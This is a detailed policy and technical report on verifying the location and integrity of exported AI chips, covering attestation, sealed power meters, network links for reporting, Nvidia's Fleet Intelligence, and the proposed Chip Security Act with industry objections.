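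A timed challenge shows that the operator can reach enough computing power, but not where the chips are. Using a chip 2,600 km away would add only about 26 milliseconds to a one-second task, so the monitor still needs signed pings to check location.

The main drawback of a challenge that fills the memory is that the operator has to save the running job first and reload it afterwards. If this took five minutes once a week, the fleet would lose 0.05 percent of its working time, though stopping a large training run may be more disruptive than that. Gloria Z also cautions that research on related checks has used small models and that nobody has yet shown the checks working in production.

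### Evidence from outside the chip

A forged report can contain any usage figure, but it doesn't change how much electricity the building uses. If forged reports show 2,400 absent chips running at 1,200 watts each, the reported total will include 2.88 megawatts that a sealed meter will not record. Even a meter that could be wrong by 600 kilowatts, like the one in the earlier example, would show the gap.

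An operator could get around this in two simple ways. They could use up the missing power with heaters, which at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $2 million a year, much less than the value of 2,400 advanced chips. Or they could forge reports showing that the missing chips are idle and so need little power. A timed challenge works well against the second method, because a chip that is really idle should be able to complete the challenge in time.

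Gloria Z suggests combining power readings with measurements of network traffic and random challenges, so that a cheat has to keep the same false story consistent across all of them. The monitor could also choose some of the jobs that an operator has declared and run them again. If 1 percent of the declared jobs were invented to cover for hidden work, checking 300 chosen at random would find at least one about 95 percent of the time:

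1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Recomputation finds declared work that never happened, but it can't detect undeclared work, and even a small amount of that may matter. In Gloria Z's example, a data center has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Secretly using 1 percent of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. One proposed AI treaty sets that total as a strict limit.

Gathering outside evidence costs more than most of the other defences. Somebody has to install sealed meters and return to check the seals. The monitor also needs suitable hardware to repeat a job, and access to the operator's models and data, perhaps inside a protected machine that keeps them secret.

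### One stolen key or a flaw in every chip

A shared flaw can do far more damage than one stolen key, but how much depends on what the flaw exposes.

| What has gone wrong | Effort for each further chip | Chips whose reports are in doubt | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's key is stolen | Another physical attack | 1 | Revoke the key |
| Every chip has the same physical weakness | Another physical attack | Any that the attacker could have reached | Sealed enclosures now, new hardware later |
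| A software flaw allows tampering but leaves the root secrets safe | Very little | All that lack the update | Update, then raise the minimum version |
| A software flaw exposes the root secrets | Very little | All | Replace the chips or rely on outside evidence |
| Somebody steals the manufacturer's certificate-signing key | None | All, including chips that don't exist | Issue new certificates from a new root |

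WireTap and TEE.fail belong in the second row. Every affected processor has the same weakness, but the attacker has to work on each machine separately.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a software flaw that an update can fix. The flaw could let an attacker who controls the server interfere with protected virtual machines. The notice lists the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept for each processor series. AMD released the main server updates in November and December 2025 but did not publish the notice until April 14, 2026. A monitor that relied on public notices would have accepted the flawed versions for about four months after the first fixes, so monitors should arrange to get such warnings privately.

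Shen and Qin found a more serious problem. A software attack on one generation of AMD server processors can expose the root secret from which all the version keys are derived. Whoever holds that secret can forge reports for any firmware version, so raising the minimum version no longer helps. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an older flaw. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the company fixed that flaw in 2021. But the update protects a machine only if its owner keeps it installed, and in remote monitoring the owner is the party who might forge reports.

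After a leak like this, the monitor should treat signed reports from that chip generation as unsupported statements by the operator. Revoking every key at once would cut off honest operators too, so the monitor would probably have to keep the chips in service and rely instead on sealed power meters, fleet-wide timed challenges and visits, which don't depend on the stolen secrets.

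## Network connections a monitored data center needs

Reports, licence renewals and location replies have to leave the data center, and most of the equipment they pass through belongs to the operator. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a working example. According to Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide, Nvidia hosts the central service and the customer installs an *agent* on each server. The agent is a small program that collects data and sends it out.

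| Stage | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Signs the report | The manufacturer writes the firmware, and the operator holds the chip |
| Host server | The driver and agent fetch the report and send it | Operator |
| Management network | Carries the report to the edge of the site, usually apart from training traffic | Operator |
| Site gateway or firewall | Blocks or passes each connection | Operator |
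| Internet | Carries the report to the monitor | Network companies |
| Monitor's servers | Check the signature and record the arrival time | Monitor |
| Manufacturer's services | Supply reference values and revocation status | Manufacturer |

The operator can easily cut this path. According to Nvidia's *Usage* page, one command stops the agent, and another deletes its credentials and the addresses it reports to.

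The agent's default settings suit maintenance better than tamper detection. Nvidia's *Configuration* page lists default intervals of one minute for health readings, one hour for the inventory and 24 hours for attestation. Altered firmware could therefore run for most of a day before the next signed report. The operator can shorten the attestation interval to five minutes or turn attestation off, so a monitor's rules should specify the interval.

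### How much data the reports add up to

If each of 100,000 chips sends 10 kilobytes an hour, the fleet produces:

100,000 × 10 KB × 24 = 24 GB a day

24 GB × 8 / 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2 megabits a second

A home internet connection could carry the chips' reports. A year of reports totals about 8.8 terabytes, which fits on one large disk. Even if the chips reported every minute, the traffic would average only 133 megabits a second.

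The monitor has to spread the reports out over each hour. If all 100,000 chips reported in the same second, they would need 8 gigabits a second for that second and almost no bandwidth for the rest of the hour. Assigning each chip a minute and second to report avoids this at no extra expense.

Bandwidth is therefore rarely the constraint. The harder problems are keeping the connection available, limiting its delay, and satisfying the site's security staff.

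### A live outbound connection

In the simplest arrangement, the agent opens an encrypted web connection to the monitor whenever a report is due. The monitor sends a nonce over the same connection, and the chip signs it. The firewall has to permit outgoing connections to one address but no incoming ones.

Hourly reports reveal a wrong measurement within about an hour. All the remote signals remain available, including location timing, which needs a live exchange between the chip and a landmark. The landmark would normally start that exchange from outside, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that the chip can start it instead. The landmark could then send its challenge over the connection the chip opened.

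Delays inside the site make the location estimate less certain. Many companies route outgoing traffic through a *proxy*, a server that forwards connections for other machines, and Nvidia's agent supports this. At 100 km per millisecond, a proxy that adds 5 milliseconds to the round trip enlarges the circle's radius by 500 km. The site could let location replies bypass the proxy.

Short interruptions can also leave gaps in the record. By default, Nvidia's agent retries a failed upload up to three times and keeps readings on the server for 24 hours. But each upload covers only the last minute, so readings from a longer outage may never reach the monitor unless somebody changes that setting.

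An attacker could use the connection to get in by exploiting a flaw in the agent, or by taking over the monitor's server and sending malicious replies. The site can reduce the damage by running the agent with few privileges and keeping it off the network that carries training data. It should also leave the agent's optional network port closed. Nvidia provides the port so that other monitoring tools can read the data, but the port uses unencrypted HTTP.

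### A gateway that sends reports in batches

Some sites will not let every server connect to outside networks, even through a proxy. They can collect the reports at one gateway, which sends them together every few hours. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, an IETF draft (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), describes a related arrangement in which a broker continuously streams evidence to subscribed verifiers.

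A wrong measurement takes roughly one reporting interval plus one batch interval to reach the monitor, or about seven hours with hourly reports and six-hour batches. The gateway should forward every chip's signed report, because a summary such as "all chips passed" would require the monitor to trust the gateway. The full reports are small enough to send.

If the monitor sends 24 nonces each morning for the day's hourly reports, the operator could have an untampered chip sign all 24 reports at once, alter the chip, and submit the reports one by one. A signed running time in each report would expose this, because reports that should be an hour apart would show nearly the same running time. Alternatively, the monitor could install its own sealed gateway to release one nonce an hour.

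Location timing and timed challenges don't work through stored batches. The site could open a live connection for these checks for a few minutes a day, at times the monitor chooses. If the operator chose the times, it could reconnect a chip just for the check.

A gateway gives an attacker one machine to break into instead of thousands, and security staff can watch it closely. But if the gateway fails, the whole site stops reporting.

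### A one-way link

A *data diode* physically limits data to one direction. If it points outward, chips can send reports to the monitor, and nobody can send an attack back through the link. Birkholz and colleagues use the term "uni-directional" attestation for a device sending evidence without first receiving a request.

With hourly reports, the monitor can still detect a wrong measurement within an hour. But it can't send a nonce through the one-way diode, so it has to rely on the chip's clock or deliver a fresh value by another route. A typical quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts about ten minutes a year, which is acceptable for hourly reports if the operator can't reset the clock. Location timing and timed challenges are impossible over a one-way link.

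The monitor also can't acknowledge a report or request it again, so the 2,400 reports lost each day in the earlier example would never arrive. Sending every report twice, minutes apart, would reduce the losses to two or three a day and use only 48 GB.

An outward diode suits a site where the main risk is intrusion. If the main risk is leaks, the operator may want the diode to point inward, so that data can enter but not leave. Ordinary attestation then fails because the chip can't send a response.

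A university prototype works around this with a trusted *token*, a computer about the size of a USB stick. The monitor programs the token and sends it to the server room in a tamper-evident envelope. The process then works as follows:

1. The monitor sends a nonce in through the diode.
2. The token questions the server's Trusted Platform Module on the monitor's behalf and checks the answers.
3. The token signs and encrypts a transcript of the exchange.
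4. The transcript leaves through the server room's camera feed or a separate outward diode.

The monitor doesn't have to trust the token's result, because the transcript includes evidence signed by the server's own security chip. An AI chip's signed report could be sent the same way.

The main weakness is physical custody of the token. The prototype's designers found that an attacker with enough unwatched access to the token could take control of it. They also assume the server sits in a sealed enclosure that erases its secrets if somebody breaks in. In a monitored data center, the operator controls the room and probably the camera too, so the monitor would have to supply its own camera, seal the token in place and check the seals later.

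*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a landmark could be a tamper-protected device, so a sealed token inside the building might also time the chips' replies. This would show that the chips were near the token, but the seals or an inspector would have to confirm where the token was.

### Licences and logs carried by hand

An *air-gapped* site has no connection to outside networks, so somebody has to carry data in and out. The operator can use a connected office to request licences, by email or through the web portal that Petrie suggests, and staff can then bring the licences in on a storage device.

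The same courier can carry reports out. At 10 KB an hour per chip, a week's reports for 100,000 chips come to 168 GB, which fits on one portable drive. Nvidia's agent has an offline mode that writes its readings to files, but the drive must also hold the chips' signed reports.

A courier can also deliver nonces. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device can receive a nonce before a restart and include it in the evidence it collects afterwards. If the monitor sent a new nonce each week and required a restart, it would know that each chip had loaded approved firmware at least once since the delivery.

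If a courier collected the reports weekly and took a day to deliver them, the monitor might not learn for eight days that a measurement was wrong or that a chip had stopped reporting. Expiring licences would limit how long a stolen chip could run in the meantime, and a two-week licence would allow for one late courier.

Air-gapped sites can't take part in location timing with an outside landmark. Avellar and Grunewald describe a possible substitute, the *random return request*. The US government would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy, consulate or commercial office. If 2,400 of 100,000 chips were missing, 100 random requests would have a 91 percent chance of including at least one of them:

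1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

A smuggler might still fly a chip back in time, and a secret facility might refuse to release hardware that has processed secret data.

Drives carried into a site can also bring in malware. The site should copy incoming files through a separate scanning machine and accept only small files in a fixed format.

The table compares the four arrangements, assuming hourly reports, six-hour batches and a weekly courier.

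| Arrangement | Longest wait for a wrong measurement | Signals lost | New way into the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live outbound connection | 1 hour | None | A flaw in the agent, or malicious replies from a hijacked monitor |
| Gateway with batches | 7 hours | Location timing and timed challenges, unless the site opens a live path | A flaw in the gateway |
| Outward one-way link | 1 hour | Live nonces, retries on request, location timing and timed challenges | None over the link |
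| Courier | 8 days | Prompt notice of silence, location timing and timed challenges | Infected drives |

A live outbound connection is the best choice wherever the site will accept one. The outward diode is a good option for sites that won't, but the chips then need trustworthy clocks, and the monitor needs some other evidence of their location.

### What classified and sovereign sites permit

There is no general rule for which network connections classified computing sites allow, because each government sets its own rules and publishes only some of them. The products that companies sell for restricted sites give some indication of what is allowed. Some *sovereign* data centers, which keep data and operations under one country's control, use the internet freely, while others are as isolated as a military site.

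A common approach is to allow a few named connections and block everything else. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* does this for systems that run encrypted AI models. Incoming traffic must pass through an approved gateway, and outgoing traffic may reach only a few services, such as the one that releases decryption keys. The site's security team receives attestation logs with "no payload data", meaning none of the data the system is processing. Such a site could add the monitor as another approved destination.

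Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* confirms that even a local verifier gets reference values and revocation data from the cloud, so fully isolated sites need their own copies. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores this data on site. Nvidia recommends it for air-gapped systems and strict data sovereignty requirements, and customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it.

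Trust Outpost lets a site check its own chips, but an outside monitor learns nothing unless the site also sends it the signed reports. The site's stored revocation list can also go out of date. If the site updated its copy once a month, a chip with a revoked key could keep passing for up to a month. The monitor should therefore collect the reports and check them again against its own current list.

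Security staff will also want to know what the reports could leak. If an attacker inside the site could hide stolen data in every byte of the 24 GB that leaves each day, they could copy out an AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in 42 days. If each report were only 500 bytes, with one combined hash in place of a long list, the theft would take more than two years. A fixed, readable format would slow it further by leaving fewer bytes for the attacker to choose. The chip should sign each report but leave it unencrypted until it reaches the gateway, so that staff can read everything before it leaves the site.

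### When the monitor's own service fails

A monitor that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a chip is flagged after missing three hourly check-ins, one three-hour outage would flag all 100,000 chips. Two servers with that availability would be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year if they failed independently. But they may share software, certificates or a network provider, so they should use different ones where possible.

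The monitor may also depend on a verification service run by another company. Intel warns that if Nvidia's service is slow, a nonce may expire before the check finishes, and recommends that clients retry. Changes to a service's rules can also interrupt verification. Nvidia announced that its attestation services would require access keys from August 15, 2025, so a customer's healthy GPUs could have failed verification if the customer missed the notice.

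Software bugs can also look like tampering. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list a bug that stopped the agent from sending data when the GPU driver hung. Another made GB200 GPUs appear in the inventory with duplicate serial numbers, which a monitor might mistake for cloned chips. Nvidia has since fixed both bugs and separated the agent's check-ins from its other data, so that a failure in one need not look like a failure in the other.

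In version 1.7, Nvidia added an option, off by default, that automatically removes machines from the list after they have been offline for a set period. This keeps a maintenance screen tidy, but it is risky for an export monitor, which needs a permanent record of the chips that stopped reporting.

If the monitor's clock jumped forward by three hours, the monitor could mark every chip as late and reject certificates that were still valid. Several independent time sources would help prevent this. Clock errors affect location timing less, because the landmark times the whole round trip with one clock and needs only an accurate interval. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that an attacker who controls a landmark can falsify its timings, so no location verdict should depend on a single landmark.

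### How an expired certificate can silence a whole fleet

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its 2G, 3G and 4G data services, according to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. SoftBank's network in Japan failed minutes later, according to BTW Media. Tens of millions of subscribers lost mobile data, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*. Both companies used the same Ericsson software, and Ericsson's initial finding, quoted in Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage*, was that the main cause was an expired certificate in two versions of that software.

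The certificate was part of the phone networks' own equipment, but a chip monitor could fail in the same way. If the certificate on the monitor's server expired, every agent would correctly refuse to connect, and all 100,000 chips would stop reporting at once while still working normally. If a certificate for the reference values expired instead, the reports would arrive but fail their checks. In Intel's sample token, the certificates for the VBIOS and driver reference values expire on October 17 and December 8, 2027. Unless Nvidia replaced them in time, every GPU with those versions would probably begin to fail its checks on the same day.

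The pattern of a failure helps the monitor locate its cause. O2 and SoftBank are on different continents and lost service within minutes of each other, which pointed to something they shared. Similarly, if chips in several countries and under several operators go silent together, the monitor should suspect its own service first. It could also keep a few chips of its own at different sites and have them report through the same system. If those chips go silent too, the fault is almost certainly on the monitor's side.

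Preventing problems from expired certificates is mostly routine. The monitor should renew certificates months ahead, give its spare servers different expiry dates, and test what happens when a certificate expires. Air-gapped sites must receive the replacement before the old certificate expires, because a repair would have to wait for the courier. If the certificate is built into chip firmware, replacing it changes the firmware's measurement, so the new reference values must be ready first.

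An operator could also cause an outage deliberately. In a *denial-of-service* attack, the attacker floods a server with traffic so that real messages can't get through. An operator who wanted to remove two chips could hire someone to flood the monitor, which would hide those two among 100,000 silent chips. Firewalls and spare capacity make this harder. The chips' stored measurements would later show which ones had kept running.

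If licences expire while the monitor is down, honest operators lose computing time. But if the monitor extended every licence automatically during an outage, an operator about to be refused a licence would have a reason to attack the service. It seems safer to let each chip hold enough licences to outlast a likely repair, perhaps a week's worth, and to require the stored measurements before issuing more.

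The monitor also has to handle the surge of retries when the outage ends. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs that reports hourly, with eight GPUs in each request, normally sends about 3.5 verification requests a second. If every server retried within a minute of the service's return, the rate would be 208 a second. Rate limits that protect the service from overload could then reject requests from legitimate servers, so each agent should wait a random time before retrying.

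## Reporting duties in current products and US law

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a working remote monitor for AI chips. It began as a free maintenance tool to help data center owners find overheating and failing GPUs. A year after announcing it, Nvidia is making it compulsory for some foreign customers. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of advanced chips to have some way of checking for diversion.

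### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The agent on each server sends its readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia says these readings include power, temperature, load, memory errors, the condition of the links between GPUs, and driver and firmware versions. The agent can read these values but cannot change a GPU's settings. Its source code is public, so customers can check what data it sends.

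Nvidia's *Get inventory report* sets out what an auditor could receive. Each server has one entry, which includes:

- the serial numbers and unique identifiers of its GPUs
- the server's internet addresses
- a location, with city, country and coordinates
- the result and time of the last integrity check
- the dates on which the server joined and left the service

A fleet of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would fill 12,500 entries, one per server. A regulator could compare these entries with a list of approved serial numbers by computer in seconds. If somebody had removed 2,400 chips, as in the Malaysian case, about 300 servers would be missing or marked as gone.

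### Two signatures that prove different things

The firmware check is the strongest part of Fleet Intelligence because it uses the GPU attestation described earlier. However, the product offers the check only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It supports older chips such as the A100 and H100 only for inventory and health monitoring, even though the H100 can produce the same kind of signed report. Fleet Intelligence therefore does not attest many of the chips already abroad.

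Nvidia adds a second signature when a customer downloads a signed inventory report, which is intended for audits and regulators. According to Nvidia, a successful check proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the entries are true, because if the operator's server sent in a false serial number, Nvidia would sign a file containing it.

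| Information | Where it comes from | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware measurements on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | The GPU | The GPU |
| Pass or fail on those measurements | Nvidia's attestation service | Nvidia |
| Serial numbers and software versions | The agent on the operator's server | Nvidia signs the finished file |
| Location | An estimate | Nvidia signs the finished file |
| Temperature, power and load | The agent on the operator's server | Nobody |

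The customer also chooses what goes into the signed file, because the request for a signature can limit the report to certain sites, groups of servers, labels or dates. A report that leaves out one building will still pass the signature check. An auditor should therefore ask for a report on the whole fleet and compare it with export records, which the operator did not write.

The integrity check has six possible results, including "Unverified", "Unsupported" and "Unknown", which helps an auditor avoid mistaking an old GPU or a broken connection for tampering. In Nvidia's sample entry, the status is "Verified" even though the overall attestation result is false and an error message indicates a nonce mismatch. These are presumably placeholder values, but an audit should not rely on the status alone.

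Another report helps find firmware that is genuine but out of date by comparing the driver and firmware versions in a fleet with Nvidia's security bulletins. It lists the affected machines and the version that fixes each flaw. A monitor could use it to set the minimum versions recommended earlier.

### How precise the location is

Nvidia's list of fields doesn't include the method for calculating the coordinates, but *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Reuters report that the software uses signal delay.

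Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait, or to distinguish two data centers in the same city. If an export approval names a particular building, the regulator will need an inspection or a very close landmark to confirm that the chips are there.

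The operator may also be able to influence the estimate. The agent can send its traffic through a proxy, and the public internet address in the record may then be the proxy's. Someone who moved the servers could leave the proxy in place. Timing would reveal this only if Nvidia measured the full round trip to the server.

### Who sees the readings

The customer sees its own fleet in the portal, and cloud providers can share some of the data with their tenants. Nvidia hosts the service and collects anonymous information on faults across all its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, is involved only when it audits a customer. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data at other times.

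Nvidia is therefore the only party outside the customer and its tenants that could notice a missed check-in on the day it happens. The software is well suited to this because each agent regularly signals that it is still running. According to Nvidia's release notes, the dashboard shows when each machine was last seen and what share of the fleet has been online over the past ten days.

But the customer controls many of the settings. Nvidia's *Settings* describes mute rules, which hide alerts about a chosen component across the entire fleet, and lets the customer choose how long the service keeps data. The default is 365 days, so if an auditor visited every 18 months, the first six months of data since the last visit could be gone. Nvidia's configuration page explains that the customer can also tell the agent to leave out machine information, events or health checks.

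These options are sensible for a maintenance tool, whose users want fewer irrelevant alerts. An export monitor would have to lock them or record every change. Machines that the service removes automatically after a long absence already remain in inventory reports, with the date of removal.

### From an optional tool to a condition for customers

In December 2025, Nvidia announced the service as optional software that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs had no kill switches or hardware tracking. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the software would monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory". The company had not formally confirmed that it could locate a GPU.

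Before Nvidia made the tool mandatory, cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use the tool. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) singles out Nvidia's partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore, where the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers also apply.

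The announcement left out much of what a monitoring scheme needs. Voltgrid News notes that it gives no start date, no list of covered chips and no penalty for an operator that declines. It also does not specify what happens when an enrolled server stops reporting.

The requirement is also limited to companies that rent out GPUs, so a foreign bank, university or ministry that buys chips for its own use appears to fall outside it. But Nvidia will continue to check shipments at customers' sites, which could catch some of what the software misses.

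Nvidia imposed this rule on its customers and could relax it just as easily. A legal duty would be harder to drop and could also bind Nvidia's competitors.

### What the Chip Security Act would accept as a check

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) is a blog post by a critic with no legal training, but it quotes the March text directly. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

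The definition is broad. A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman counts about four options and says that any one of them would be enough, with Commerce choosing which. Newsroom America describes three of them, which would give a monitor very different evidence:

| Mechanism | Source of the evidence | When it would reveal that 2,400 chips had left |
|---|---|---|
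| Periodic inspection or inventory | Someone who visits the site | At the next visit, unless the operator brings the chips back for it |
| Company attestation | A statement by the company | When the company admits it |
| Ping-based location | Timed replies from the chip | At the next check, unless somebody has copied the keys |

"Attestation" here means a company's own statement about its chips, not a signed measurement from a chip.

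Inspections can fail too. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them, as the smuggler in the Malaysian case did. If Commerce chose inspections alone, exporters could comply with the Act without any remote monitoring.

Two phrases in the March text narrow the duty further. Because the first is "destinations of concern", the mechanism would not necessarily have to detect an approved buyer in Malaysia reselling chips to an unapproved company in the same city. The second limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Location pings arguably meet that test, since prototypes exist. Sealed enclosures for AI accelerators probably do not, so a regulator could hardly require them under this clause even if a company began selling them a year later.

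Feasibility may therefore become a legal dispute as well as a technical one. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the measures. The industry's trade association, however, has publicly expressed doubt.

The stricter version introduced in May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days instead of a year and required mechanisms that verify location, so inspections alone would not have been enough. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the 180-day deadline would fall in late June 2027 and the one-year deadline at the end of December 2027. Rehman notes that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

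### When somebody would have to report a chip

For remote monitoring, the trigger for reporting to the government matters most. The 2025 text required companies with an export licence or other authorisation to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Tampering included attempts to disable, spoof or circumvent the location check.

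The reporting duty covers much of what a monitor might find. Two replies signed with the same key but sent from cities 2,600 km apart would surely count as credible information, and a failed firmware measurement might too. But the duty depends on what the exporter knows, so a company that monitors its chips carefully takes on more legal risk than one that collects no readings, which will rarely have anything to report. A chip that stops answering may not trigger the duty, because silence usually has an innocent cause.

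The March 2026 version appears to address this by requiring a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, while allowing time for repair. Under such a rule, an exporter could not avoid reporting by not checking, and it would eventually have to report a missed check-in to the government if the problem was not fixed.

The time allowed for repair would decide how many reports the government receives. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 chips has 140 new silent chips a day and repairs average 55 hours, the upper estimates used earlier. If repair times follow the same exponential pattern, the share still unfinished after T hours is:

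e^(−T/55)

| Time allowed for repair | Share still silent at the end | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 27% | 38 a day |
| 1 week | 4.7% | 7 a day |
| 2 weeks | 0.2% | About 2 a week |

Chips beyond repair would add one or two reports a day unless the operator could account for them separately. A two-week deadline would keep the paperwork manageable, but it is also long enough to ship chips from Malaysia to China. A sensible compromise would allow two weeks for an ordinary repair but require a prompt report when many chips stop checking in at the same time without explanation.

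What counts as a failed confirmation also depends on the mechanism. A ping fails when no reply arrives, or when the reply takes too long to rule out that the chip is in a forbidden place. An inspection fails when the inspector can't find the chip. A company's statement rarely fails, so a reporting duty based on it would produce very few reports.

### Foster's plan for licences

The March requirement that Rehman quotes calls for verifying where chips have gone, but not for a way to switch them off. Foster has proposed going further. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up unless they are properly licensed under export controls.

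The second rule would legally require the disabling licences described earlier. Its effect would depend on how often the chip has to check for a licence. A chip that checks only at start-up could keep running for months after a theft if nobody turned it off, although moving it to another building would normally force a restart.

### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act's supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-November 2026, the act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).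 The group probably includes the Chip Security Act, and Scott's backing makes the act more likely to pass.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), stamped December 8, was not yet law and still had a blank for the bill number. Negotiators can change a measure when they add it to the defence bill, so anyone planning to comply should check the final wording for the deadline, the permitted mechanisms and the reporting trigger.

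### What neither the product nor the bill checks

Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Act's main requirement checks for physical tampering. Fleet Intelligence can detect altered firmware on recent GPUs, but it has no enclosure alarm, impedance measurement or signed usage meter. The requirement in the March text concerns whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. If an operator cut a wire to disable a limit and left the chip in its approved building, both checks could miss the tampering.

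They also do not show who is using a chip. A company in Malaysia could keep every GPU in its rack, pass every location check and rent the computing power to a customer in China. The Commerce Department's remote-access rules are meant to deal with this, but a regulator would have to check customer records to enforce them, because the chip's reports would be the same for any customer.

Chips that have never been switched on are another gap. A smuggler can ship them onward in their original crates without having to disable a reporting agent or causing a missed check-in, because the chips have not started reporting. To detect this, the regulator would need to know which serial numbers should have appeared by a certain date, and ask the buyer about any that had not. Chips exported before the Act takes effect may also escape its main requirement, which applies when a company exports or transfers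 a chip.

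## Industry objections to chips that report home, and the replies

Chip companies and their trade groups have mostly argued for less monitoring, though the gaps in Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act could be a reason to ask for stricter monitoring. They object to *phone-home features*, a term critics and the press use for any function that makes a chip report to its maker or a government. Some objections apply to all such reporting, and others only to schemes that could also shut a chip down.

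### A new way in for attackers

Any program that accepts messages from outside gives attackers a target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, made this argument against the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025. American military, government and infrastructure sites use the same chips that are exported, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location check might learn where those chips are or disrupt them. Old chips could keep the flaw for years. R Street Institute complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* (2026) that attaching the Act to the defence bill is inhibiting debate.

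The best-known statement of the objection is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote it in August 2025 after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

Nvidia and the Center both cite the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data field that let the government decrypt their calls. The field's checksum was only 16 bits long, so a forger needed about 65,000 tries. The Center writes that this flaw allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor, when in fact it let users keep their calls encrypted and shut the government out. Clipper is therefore a poor example of outsiders breaking in, but a better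 warning for chip monitors, whose main adversary is also the user.

The SolarWinds attack supports the objection better. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program for monitoring computer networks. The updates carried the company's genuine signature, so customers' machines accepted them. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed a compromised version. The attackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House.

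In a rebuttal called *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Act, argues that location checks would use the same secure channels as GPU attestation and could not read a customer's models or data. This is a good answer for the ping itself, because a GPU that signs a random number exposes very little that an attacker could use, and current GPUs already do this.

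This reply is weaker for the software that handles the ping. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need a reporting agent on about 12,500 servers, and a corrupted update could give an attacker a foothold on all of them. Nvidia's customers already run this risk with its drivers and firmware, which have deeper access than the agent. But an operator who distrusts the agent can remove it only if it is optional.

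Attackers could also target the monitor's records, which could show the location and size of large AI fleets. The rebuttal is that operators already collect power readings, which can reveal more than a location accurate to about 50 miles. That is true, but those readings are spread among many operators, whereas a central monitor would hold records on all of them. The monitor could reduce the damage from a break-in by keeping only what it needs, such as a signed statement that a chip is in a permitted region.

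### From reporting to a kill switch

Nvidia compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company objects that hackers and hostile governments would try to take over any single control that could stop every chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that a shutdown could endanger lives if the chips were running health care or critical infrastructure without a backup.

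Criminals have already misused this kind of control. In July 2021, the REvil group exploited flaws in Kaseya's VSA, a program that IT companies use to manage their customers' computers remotely. VSA could run programs on those computers, so the attackers used it to install ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached up to 1,500 businesses.

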